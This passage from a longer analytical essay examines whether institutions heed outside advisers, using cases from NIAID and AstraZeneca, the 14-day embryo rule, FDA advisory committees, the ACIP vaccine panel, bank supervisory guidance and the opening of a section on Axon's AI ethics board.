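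NIAID published the concern shortly after midnight. Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data* reproduces NIAID's warning that AstraZeneca might have used "outdated information" and given an incomplete view of how well the vaccine worked. The institute urged the company to review the data with the board and publish up-to-date figures quickly. Within three days the company released a fuller analysis, which put the vaccine's efficacy at 76 percent.

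The board objected to how AstraZeneca had presented the trial's results. This was not an ordinary override, since the company had not rejected a recommendation to stop the trial. The board took its objection to people the company could not safely ignore. It could do this easily because it was an independent group within NIAID, as WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) explains. Advisers who had been appointed by the company alone and had promised it confidentiality would have found this much harder. AstraZeneca also needed federal regulators to authorise the vaccine before it could sell it in the United States, so a damaged reputation there could have kept it out of that market.

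In remarks quoted by ContagionLive's *NIAID challenges new AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine data*, NIAID director Anthony Fauci called the product "very likely a good vaccine" and regretted that the episode might make people more hesitant to take it. He blamed the company's press release, which "wasn't completely accurate". The correction was three percentage points, and the public argument may have reduced trust in the vaccine more than the original error would have. An adviser who went to outsiders over every error of that size would soon have trouble getting sponsors to share anything.

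### Fourteen days

The limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory also began as advice. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers stop after 14 days, and Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. Researchers must stop earlier if the embryo develops a primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. Warnock admitted that a slightly different number would have worked. The committee wanted a limit that was easy to check, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14".

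Many other countries adopted the limit, some by law and some only through guidelines. The United States has no federal law that sets it, but American scientists generally treated it as binding. For decades the limit barely restricted their work, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for anything close to two weeks. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days. Both stopped before the limit, though no federal law required the New York team to stop.

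Scientists soon began asking for more time. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research changed its guidelines, replacing a ban on embryo research beyond 14 days with case-by-case review where national law allows it. The Health Council of the Netherlands later recommended a Dutch limit of 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has also recommended that the government extend the legal limit. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, proposed a maximum of 30 days. Researchers would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the regulator would enforce it as a condition of the licence.

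Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, questions whether the 14-day rule "was ever a 'moral' constraint at all". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that scientists accepted the rule while it hardly restricted them and called for an extension once they could reach the limit. Scientists also stand to gain most from an extension, and they are the ones telling the public about its benefits.

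Supporters reply that the benefits have become more realistic. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute in London welcomed the proposal because scientists understand so little about development between days 14 and 30, when organs such as the heart begin to form. Norah Fogarty of King's College London argued that research on miscarriage and congenital conditions has to cover the stages at which they arise. An extra fortnight had no scientific value when nobody could grow an embryo for two weeks, so one would expect supporters to argue for it only once someone could. The HFEA acknowledges that some people who accept embryo research still think the change is premature and would like scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before going further.

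Smajdor is right that obedience before 2016 proves very little, because laboratories could not yet keep embryos alive long enough to break the limit. The years since then are better evidence. According to an earlier briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, British laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it. Scientists who wanted more time have mostly asked publicly for a change to the limit instead of quietly continuing to day 15. If Parliament extends the limit to 30 days, laboratories probably won't be able to keep embryos alive that long at first, so researchers will again find it easy to obey, except where the regulator has set a shorter limit for their project.

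## Drug and vaccine advisory committees

Hospital ethics services seldom record whether anyone took their advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, asks outside experts to vote in public, so anyone can compare the votes with the agency's later decisions.

### How an FDA committee works

Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA had 18 committees on human drugs, each covering a field such as cancer or pain relief. Most members are doctors and scientists from outside the agency, and a few represent patients, the community or industry. Permanent members usually serve for several years. Temporary members join for a particular meeting because of their expertise, and they vote too (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*).

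The FDA decides whether to hold a committee meeting and writes the question for members to answer. It may ask whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, or whether approval should wait for another trial. Members hear the evidence and often take comments from the public. If they vote, the majority's answer becomes the recommendation. Of 759 committee meetings between 2008 and 2015, 404 included a vote, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

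The FDA can then approve the drug, refuse it or wait for more evidence, whatever the committee recommended. But the company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

### Yes votes and no votes

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on drugs and other medical products (*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, 2019). The FDA went against the advice 22 percent of the time. In three quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers, usually by withholding something they had supported.

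*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed 88 percent of the 298 votes that could be matched with a later decision. When the agency disagreed with its advisers about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than they were.

The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they mostly differ in how long the researchers waited. Daval and colleagues checked the votes on new drugs twice:

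| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had followed it after one year | FDA had followed it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. After one year, 22 drugs with a favourable vote were still waiting for approval and eight with an unfavourable vote had been approved, so the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 73 percent of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues, who also stopped counting after a year, found a very close figure. By November 2022, only five of the drugs with a favourable vote remained unapproved, while the FDA had approved 20 that its advisers had voted against.

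This asymmetry arises partly because an approval has to happen only once, while a refusal has to survive every new application the company makes. A committee whose main purpose is to stop bad decisions should therefore be judged by whether its no votes still hold several years later. The overall rate of 88 percent is a poor guide to that because committees voted yes more than twice as often as no.

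A late approval may not be an override, however, because the company could have run new trials in the meantime. The median drug that won approval after a no vote waited 700 days, compared with 74 days after a yes vote. The 66 no votes were followed by 26 approvals. Before six of them, the FDA took the drug back to a committee, which changed its answer to yes. In the other 20 cases, the advisers who had objected never got to vote on whether the new evidence answered their objections.

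The FDA rarely asked its advisory committees a second time. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this literature, concludes that the agency was protecting its reputation. The figures don't establish that motive, because the agency would also have had no reason to ask again if a new trial had settled the matter. The FDA more clearly overrode its advisers on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib. In both cases the advisers voted to wait for the results of a trial, and the FDA approved the drug before the results arrived.

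Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a divided committee than from a united one. A 7 to 6 vote gives the agency little evidence about which side is right, and some experts will defend it whatever it decides, so it has less reason to follow the majority and risks less by overriding it. Media coverage made no measurable difference. MedCity News (2019) reported that Joseph Ross, a co-author of the study, found this surprising. The result counts slightly against the idea that publicity protects advisers from being overruled, although nearly all these votes were public, and the study could only compare more coverage with less.

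### Fewer meetings

The FDA continued to follow most of the advice it received, but it asked for advice less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An earlier study they cite found that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010, but only 6 percent of those approved in 2021.

The decline in meetings began years before the pandemic, and the FDA could hold meetings by video, so the pandemic can't explain it. Preparing for a meeting is expensive, and the agency may have decided that its own reviewers could handle more of the work. It may also have avoided meetings that looked likely to go badly. The share of votes it followed should have risen if it mainly skipped those meetings and fallen if it mainly skipped easy cases, but the share stayed roughly level. That fits a general loss of interest in outside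 advice at least as well as a plan to avoid difficult meetings.

Some individual decisions to bypass advisers look more deliberate. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised it without consulting them again. RAPS reported that the earlier study's researchers had questioned whether the FDA had "stable, transparent criteria" for choosing which drugs to refer. Without such criteria, outsiders can't easily tell whether the agency is avoiding its advisers or making a routine decision.

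### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known override concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. In a later analysis of fuller data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial showed no such benefit.

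In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial, taken alone, was strong evidence that the drug worked. Eight said no, one said yes and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked whether the trial could serve as the main evidence once everything else was considered. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, but on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, on condition that the company runs a further trial. The measurement here was the amount of plaque. The approval therefore depended on whether clearing plaque was likely to help patients, which the agency had not asked the committee.

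Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, was later the senior author of the study by Daval and colleagues, so the concern in that study about neglected advisers comes partly from someone who had been one.

The override damaged the FDA's credibility considerably. Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated and reported in December 2022 that the agency had worked unusually closely with Biogen and failed to document many of their contacts. Biogen fared worse. It first priced the drug at $56,000 a year, then halved the price when few doctors would prescribe it. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024.

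Yet nobody punished the FDA or reversed the approval, and the agency kept the power it had used. In January 2023 it gave accelerated approval to lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, without convening the committee first. Later that year it consulted advisers about full approval, and they voted unanimously in favour. Lecanemab's main trial had found a modest slowing of decline, which lends some support to the FDA's assumption that clearing plaque helps patients, though it doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

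In the inequality G ≤ pS + R + dV, the reputational loss R was large and the expected punishment pS was close to zero. Medicare limited the effect of the override more than either of these did, because an override is worth much less when a second decision-maker also has to agree. The FDA could put the drug on the market, but it couldn't make Medicare pay for it, and most of the patients were old enough to be on Medicare.

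### How vaccine advice acquired legal force

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should have, and when. It advises the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who can reject its recommendations. The government founded it in 1964 and made it a formal federal advisory committee in 1972, with requirements for public meetings and independent expert review. Working groups study the evidence and draft proposals, which the full committee debates and votes on.

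Other laws then tied insurance coverage and public funding to those votes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private health plans to cover a vaccine at no charge to the patient if ACIP recommends it and the CDC adopts the recommendation. The Vaccines for Children programme supplies free vaccines to children who are uninsured or whose families have low incomes. Since 1993 ACIP has had the authority to decide, rather than only advise, which vaccines that programme covers, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

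These powers made capturing the committee more useful than overriding it. A CDC director who rejects a recommendation blocks only that one and has to defend the decision against the experts who made it. But with a friendly committee, a health secretary can change what insurers and the government pay for and present the change as expert advice.

### Replacing the committee

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members of ACIP and appointed others, saying that a clean sweep was necessary to restore public confidence. That September the new panel recommended against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). At the same meeting it weakened the recommendation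 for COVID-19 vaccines, and in December it weakened the recommendation for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B.

On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children, bringing the list closer to Denmark's. Techdirt, a technology and policy blog openly hostile to Kennedy, saw no sign that the new panel had asked for this. If that is right, Kennedy replaced his advisers and then bypassed their replacements. That would be odd if he had wanted the panel mainly for advice or cover. Perhaps even sympathetic members would have taken too long, or asked for evidence the department didn't have.

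The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued over the replacements and the changes in policy. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge, largely sided with them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such panels to be balanced, and Murphy found that Kennedy had instead picked "distinctly unqualified" people. The order barred 13 appointees from serving, blocked the January changes to the childhood schedule and set aside the new panel's votes (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

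The law that Murphy applied to the appointments is an unusual legal backstop. It restricted whom the government could appoint to ACIP, so Kennedy ran into legal trouble for replacing the committee, even though federal law would have let the CDC reject its recommendations.

The government appealed only against the bar on the 13 appointees, not the parts of the order that blocked the new schedule and set aside the votes. Matthew Zorn, its lawyer, argued in October that the bar had left the committee without enough members to act, and that Kennedy hesitated to appoint more because a judge might block them too. David Barron, the appeal court's chief judge, said the order didn't explain why the law authorised blocking the appointees, or exactly what harm this was meant to address. The medical groups' lawyer replied that blocking them protected public health.

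In June 2026 the government gave ACIP a new charter that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on assessing other ways to prevent disease. Critics feared that this would help Kennedy limit access to vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. Within about a year, the department had replaced the committee's members, changed its remit and apparently bypassed it.

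### A committee that doesn't meet

ACIP had not met since Murphy's ruling when the appeal court heard the case on 6 October. It had cancelled two meetings, and a third, due later that month, was likely to be cancelled too. Another panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). Meanwhile, President Trump had continued to make vaccine policy, signing an executive order in August that called for doctors to spread childhood vaccinations over separate visits.

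Because the committee was not meeting, the CDC made no recommendation about who should have mFlusiva, a new flu vaccine that the FDA had approved and that had done well in tests on older adults. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill*, calls this a break with longstanding practice. The committee also could not consider recommending an extra early dose for babies during a measles outbreak. The standstill frustrated people on Kennedy's side of the argument too, because it reduced public discussion of whether solid evidence supported giving children fewer shots.

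Murphy's order stopped a captured committee from issuing advice but couldn't replace it with an independent one. That was still an improvement for anyone who thought the new members' advice was dangerous, but the order also left the country without a federal committee to recommend the vaccines that nobody disputed.

### Where the deference went

Doctors, insurers and state governments had followed ACIP for decades, but they did not automatically trust Kennedy's appointees. Medical societies published their own vaccine recommendations. By October 2026, they had been trying to fill the committee's role for more than a year, according to The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026). The Vaccine Integrity Project began reviewing the evidence and publishing its search methods so that others could check how it reached its conclusions.

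In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations based on advice from medical societies. By the summer of 2026 state legislators had introduced more than 400 bills on vaccines and passed nine laws, according to CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters*. That total reflects how unsettled the subject had become, but it doesn't show how many states were moving away from the CDC.

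The insurers' response is stronger evidence, because following the old advice cost them money. In September 2025 AHIP, the main trade association for health insurers, announced that its members would keep covering every vaccine that ACIP had recommended at the start of that month. The coverage would last until the end of 2026, even if the committee's new members reversed its earlier advice. Insurers also had a commercial reason to do this, since vaccinating people is often cheaper than treating them.

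Deference also shifted away from the CDC itself. When an audience member at an infectious disease conference in autumn 2026 asked how doctors should treat changes to the agency's web pages, Demetre Daskalakis told them "to rely on other sources". He had run the CDC's immunisation centre until he resigned in August 2025.

Kennedy couldn't make people who had trusted the committee's old members trust their replacements. But the committee kept its legal powers even as trust shifted to the medical societies. A medical society can't add a vaccine to the Vaccines for Children list or compel an insurer to pay, and the insurers' promise was voluntary and had an end date. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told the same conference that the societies lacked the resources to replace a working ACIP, and called their efforts "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one".

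Much of this evidence comes from parties to the dispute. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes IDSA Reporter, is one of the groups that sued. Published recommendations show what the societies advise, but it would be more useful to know how many doctors and parents follow them. People who already distrusted the old committee may well have trusted Kennedy's more.

The health department is accepting nominations for new ACIP members until 31 December 2026, and the Infectious Diseases Society is urging qualified experts to apply. Anyone appointed will serve under the June charter and will have a narrower role in recommending vaccines than the members Kennedy removed had.

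## Central bank guidance to banks

A bank that ignores its supervisor's advice takes a bigger risk than the FDA does when it ignores its advisers, who cannot punish it. The bank's supervisor also inspects it and can restrict its business or fine it. Banks may follow the advice because they respect the supervisor's judgment or simply because they fear its powers.

Supervisory guidance sets out how a supervisor thinks banks should behave. It doesn't have the force of law, so a bank can follow it or reject it. It is unrelated to forward guidance, in which a central bank says publicly where it expects to set its own interest rates, without asking anyone to do anything.

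### Eyebrows and windows

For decades after the Second World War, the Bank of England supervised banks largely by informal request. People in the City of London used to say that the governor could control a bank by raising his eyebrows. Parliament gave the Bank power to issue formal directions in 1946, but the Bank never used it. Its requests worked on a small circle of established banks that depended on its goodwill. They were much less effective with the "fringe" banks outside that circle, which grew quickly in the 1960s and early 1970s, partly by making loans that the Bank had asked the established banks to limit. Many fringe banks got into trouble from 1973, and in 1979 Parliament introduced a licensing system.

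The Bank of Japan had a more precise method called window guidance, in which it told each large bank how much it could increase its lending every quarter. No statute gave it the power to set these limits, but the banks relied on its cheap loans, and it could lend less to a bank that disobeyed. The practice ended in 1991. Economists still disagree about how much it reduced total lending, since insurers and other lenders outside the scheme could make some of the loans the banks turned down.

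### Six times earnings

In March 2013 three US regulators issued joint guidance on leveraged lending, which means lending to companies that have, or are about to take on, a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. They were the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

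The *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (Federal Register, 2013) compared a company's debt with its EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of the cash it generates). Lenders commonly called a loan leveraged if the borrower's total debt was more than four times its EBITDA, and the agencies wrote that debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". Under the guidance, examiners considered a company able to repay if it could pay off all its senior secured debt (the debt with first claim on its assets), or at least half of its total debt, within five to seven years.

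Suppose a company has an EBITDA of $100 million and debts of $650 million. To repay half the debt in seven years, it must repay about $46 million a year. At an interest rate of 7 percent, it also owes $45.5 million in interest in the first year. That leaves about $8 million for taxes and new equipment, so an examiner would probably doubt that the company could repay the debt on that schedule.

The agencies said they were not adopting the guidance as a rule. But they called it their "minimum expectations", and warned that poor risk controls could contribute to a finding that a bank was engaged in unsafe and unsound practices. US law lets the agencies punish a bank for such practices but doesn't define the practices very precisely. Ignoring the guidance was therefore not itself illegal, but a bank that did so knew how its supervisor was likely to interpret the law.

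Some commenters on the draft objected that the repayment test was a restrictive "bright line". In response, the agencies moved it from the standards for making loans to the section on rating them, where they presented it as an example. This was a small concession, because a bank that wanted a good rating for its loans still had to consider the test.

### The clarification of 2014

Many banks did not fully comply at first. On 7 November 2014 the agencies published answers to 26 questions about the guidance. According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, the agencies had criticised banks for making leveraged loans that deserved less than a "pass" rating from the start. A bank could not avoid this criticism by selling the whole loan to investors. The agencies said that debt of six times EBITDA was not a strict limit,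 but that loans above it might receive extra scrutiny. Examiners would review each bank's policies and test individual loans. The agencies would also "closely scrutinize attempts to bypass supervisory expectations".

On the same day, officials told reporters that some of the banks that had not fully complied had run out of time, according to American Banker's *Regulators tighten the screws on leveraged lending*. The LSTA, the trade association for the US loan market, gave a similar account in 2018, writing that "some publicized punishments" in 2014 had made bankers realise they should probably conform more strictly.

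Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the clarification. The supervisors' data on large shared loans show the same delay. Speculative-grade term loans, which go to companies with weak credit, fell notably as a share of new lending at regulated banks only after November 2014.

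The delay is hard to explain if banks were deferring to the agencies' expertise, because the agencies knew as much about risky loans in 2013 as in 2014 and their advice had hardly changed. The likelihood of punishment, p in the inequality G ≤ pS + R + dV, had risen. But the clarification also specified more exactly what the agencies wanted, so some banks may have misunderstood the guidance until then.

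Differences in how banks responded help to separate these explanations. The agencies stated that the same standards applied to every federally regulated lender, and every lender could read the 26 answers. If confusion had been the main obstacle, smaller banks would probably have changed their lending too. The banks that examiners watched most closely responded most strongly, which fits fear better than confusion. This evidence isn't conclusive, because large banks arranged most of these loans and had more lending to cut.

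### Where the loans went

Kim and colleagues also found that leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, lenders that don't take deposits and mostly fall outside bank supervision. They found no evidence that nonbanks had laxer standards than banks. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance the additional lending. If so, some of the risk returned to the banks through these loans, which is the "revolving door" of the study's title.

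The agencies had partly foreseen this. They said in one of their 2014 answers that a bank's loan to a fund holding leveraged loans counted as indirect exposure, which the bank should measure and report as a leveraged loan. That helped supervisors see the risk, but it didn't stop banks from lending to their competitors.

The banks largely obeyed, and firms that the agencies did not supervise made some of the loans instead. Companies could therefore have gone on borrowing almost as much as before even if every supervised bank had followed the guidance perfectly. This displacement differs from a bypass, in which the people who should have taken the advice avoid it.

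The case also goes against one of the nine predictions, that decision-makers ignore advice first when they expect their rivals to ignore it. Large banks kept to the guidance while losing business to unsupervised competitors. This gave them a strong commercial reason to stop, but examiners could punish them and not their competitors. The competition seems to have had its effect later, as an argument for withdrawing the guidance.

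### How the guidance lost its force

In 2017 Republican Senator Pat Toomey asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. On 19 October the GAO concluded that it was, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Issues Opinions on Applicability of Congressional Review Act to Two Guidance*. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, but these agencies never sent the guidance, even after the GAO's opinion.

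*Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*, a history of the dispute by the law firm White & Case, describes how the agencies then retreated. In February 2018 Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell told Congress that the guidance was not binding. OCC head Joseph Otting told a finance industry group that banks had a right to make leveraged loans if they had enough capital and managed them safely. That September, the three agencies and two other regulators announced that they did not take enforcement action on the basis of guidance. They said that examiners would no longer criticise a bank for "violating" it, and that any numerical thresholds would be only examples. In 2021, after two banking associations petitioned them, the regulators turned these promises into formal rules binding on themselves.

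The regulators needed to make such promises because guidance had often worked like law. White & Case cites reports that examiners had told banks to treat the leveraged lending guidance as binding and had formally warned managers who departed from it. Even after the new rules, members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the agencies in November 2025 that examiners were still enforcing the guidance, according to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). The lawmakers wanted the guidance withdrawn, and bankers have an interest in calling unwelcome advice compulsory. But the complaint is plausible, because an examiner who may not cite a bank for ignoring guidance can still find its lending unsafe for the same reasons.

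On 5 December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance and the 2014 answers. OCC (2025) called them "overly restrictive" and blamed them for a large shift in leveraged lending from banks to nonbanks. The agencies replaced them with eight general principles and left each bank to decide what counted as a leveraged loan. Kim and colleagues' findings support the claim that the guidance moved some lending, but it probably did not cause the whole shift. Nonbank lenders also grew because low interest rates led investors to seek higher returns and because banks faced stricter capital requirements after the 2008 financial crisis.

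The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal, and its letter issuing the guidance was still on its website in July 2026. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, pointed out that it was unclear whether the Federal Reserve's expectations would still match those of the other two agencies. Some banking groups therefore had regulators that differed on the guidance. JPMorgan Chase's main bank, for example, answers to the OCC, which had dropped it, while its parent company answers to the Federal Reserve, which had not.

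### Did lending change again?

Many banks seem to have stopped keeping to the six-times figure after 2017, as the threat of punishment faded. By early 2019 the share of large new corporate loans going to borrowers with debts above six times earnings had passed its previous peaks, in 2007 and 2014. Leverage would probably have risen somewhat anyway, because investors were eager for risky loans. But the increase is what one would expect if fear of examiners, rather than agreement with the figure, had been holding leverage down.

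The effect of the 2025 withdrawal is harder to judge. Two months afterwards, when it was too early to say much more, Ocejo (2026), in *What the Rescission of the 2013 Leveraged Lending Guidance Means*, called it potentially significant for banks and borrowers. Large US banks' lending to private equity funds had reached $239 billion by October 2026, according to Buttle (2026), in *Large US banks’ lending to private equity funds reaches $239bn*. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America accounted for 80 percent of the latest quarterly increase.

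Lending to a private equity fund is different from lending to the companies it buys, however, and banks were expanding related business long before the withdrawal. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report which found that bank lending to private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies) had grown over the past decade. The market is opaque, so nobody can say exactly how much of this money ends up with heavily indebted borrowers. This growth is consistent with the revolving door, but it doesn't show that banks have gone back to making the loans themselves.

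### Dividends in the pandemic

On 27 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic shut down much of the economy, the European Central Bank (ECB) recommended that the banks it supervised pay no dividends until at least October, a request that was much easier to check. It wanted them to keep the money, which it estimated at about €30 billion, to absorb losses and continue lending. A bank that believed it was legally obliged to pay had to explain why to its supervisors immediately.

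Some banks had already paid their 2019 dividends. Nearly all the other large banks in the euro area followed the recommendation, including some that had to withdraw proposals their shareholders were about to vote on.

The Bank of England's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, made a similar request on 31 March. The five big listed banks, HSBC, Barclays, Lloyds, Royal Bank of Scotland and Standard Chartered, agreed within a day. They cancelled the dividends they still owed for 2019 and promised to pay none for the rest of 2020. The authority had written to them that it was ready to consider using its supervisory powers if they refused, so their compliance was only partly voluntary.

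Shareholders objected most loudly. Many small investors in Hong Kong relied on HSBC's dividends for income, and some organised to demand the money and threatened legal action. Bankers and investors elsewhere complained that a blanket request treated strong and weak banks alike. They also feared that investors would pay less for European bank shares if a regulator could stop dividends at any time.

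But banks had reasons to welcome a blanket request. In a crisis, a bank that cancels its dividend alone may seem to be running out of money, so a prudent board might pay just to reassure investors. If every bank stops at once, investors learn nothing about any particular bank from it. Boards could also tell angry shareholders that the regulator had insisted. Complying also cost banks less than the amount of the withheld dividends, because they kept the money and could pay it out later.

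Both supervisors relaxed their requests in stages. The ECB extended its request until January 2021, then allowed small payments within a limit based on profits and capital, and let the limit expire at the end of September 2021. The Bank of England also moved to a limit in December 2020 and removed it in July 2021. Because both supervisors lifted their restrictions, it is unknown how long banks would have obeyed an open-ended request.

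The ECB's legal position was weaker than this record suggests. It can forbid a bank to pay dividends if that bank's condition justifies it, but it had no clear power to ban them at every bank regardless of health. A strong bank might well have won in court if the ECB had tried to turn the recommendation into an order. None of the large banks seriously tested this. Any that did would have had to deal with the same supervisor for years afterwards, on dozens of matters in which the ECB had plenty of discretion.

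### Act or explain

The European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) after the 2008 crisis to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations to governments and national regulators, but it cannot license, inspect or fine anyone. Those who receive a recommendation must report what they have done or justify doing nothing, a version of "comply or explain" called "act or explain". If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the EU's Council of Ministers and may publish its view.

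The ESRB grades the responses, and its published assessments have generally found most authorities fully or largely compliant. But an authority that has done nothing can still pass if it explains itself well enough. The ESRB is also partly assessing its own members, because the governors of the national central banks sit on its main decision-making board.

The ESRB's record on housing is weaker. In November 2016 it warned Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom about risks from rising house prices and mortgage debt. A warning doesn't oblige a country to act or explain why it hasn't. In 2019 the ESRB issued recommendations, which do, to six of the eight because it thought they had not done enough. Austria received one in 2022. The United Kingdom, which had left the EU by then, was the only one that never did. Some of these countries had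 tightened their rules in the meantime, and house prices might have risen too fast for even a serious effort to contain the risks. Still, the ESRB was repeating its concerns years later, whereas euro-area banks stopped their dividends within weeks of the ECB's request.

The two cases are hard to compare because a bank board can cancel a dividend in one meeting, whereas a government that limits mortgages has to face voters who want to buy homes. Austria offers a closer comparison because it tried both advice and law on the same banks. In 2018 its financial stability board published non-binding standards for mortgages, including a deposit of about 20 percent and a maximum term of 35 years. Many banks continued to lend outside them. The ESRB recommended legally binding limits, and Austria introduced them in August 2022.

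Austrian banks ignored the voluntary limits even though regulators already had the legal power to impose binding ones. That power was evidently not enough to make the banks obey. Before November 2014, American banks had behaved the same way toward supervisors who could have punished them but had given little sign that they would.

### Deference or fear

Fear is the better explanation for most of this obedience, although banks were rarely penalized. Large American banks changed their lending when supervisors began enforcing the guidance, and riskier loans became more common after the same supervisors called it non-binding. Austria's voluntary limits failed until they became law. The dividend requests are the least clear case, because they also gave banks an excuse to withhold dividends and a way to act together.

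A supervisor can do much more to a bank than fine it. A poor examination rating can delay a merger or an expansion, and the bank usually can't discuss its rating in public because the law treats it as confidential. The bank will also deal with the same examiners next year. In the inequality, S therefore includes every future decision in which the supervisor could be less accommodating, so a bank may obey even when it would probably win a legal challenge to one piece of advice.

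Respect for supervisors' expertise must be part of why banks follow guidance, since supervisors see the confidential books of many banks and can notice a danger that no single bank would. But its effect is nearly impossible to measure, because the same body gives the advice and controls the punishment, which gives a bank good reason to say it was persuaded even if it wasn't.

American banks disliked the guidance but were afraid to defy their supervisors openly, so they opposed it indirectly. Their trade associations petitioned for limits on the use of guidance, sympathetic members of Congress questioned its legal status, and new heads of the agencies eventually withdrew it. In the terms used for other advisers, this was closer to a remit change than to an override. The banks had complied out of fear, which gave them no reason to defend the guidance when its opponents attacked it.

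After the withdrawal, the agencies could still punish unsafe lending, but they have since narrowed how they use that power. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Under these standards, a bank with a large and badly managed portfolio of leveraged loans could still get into trouble, but one that merely arranges a few loans above six times earnings and sells them on probably has much less to fear than it did in 2014.

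## Outside ethics councils at technology companies

A technology company that ignores its outside ethics council usually risks little more than embarrassment, whereas a bank that ignores its supervisor still has to deal with that supervisor for years. The company picks the council's members, often academics, lawyers and campaigners, and can generally dissolve it. Most councils can't inspect or fine the company, or block a project as a university's review board can. Members whose advice the company rejects can complain in public or resign.

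### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its dozen or so members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. They reviewed products in development, published reports and made recommendations. The board's operating principles required Axon to consult the board.

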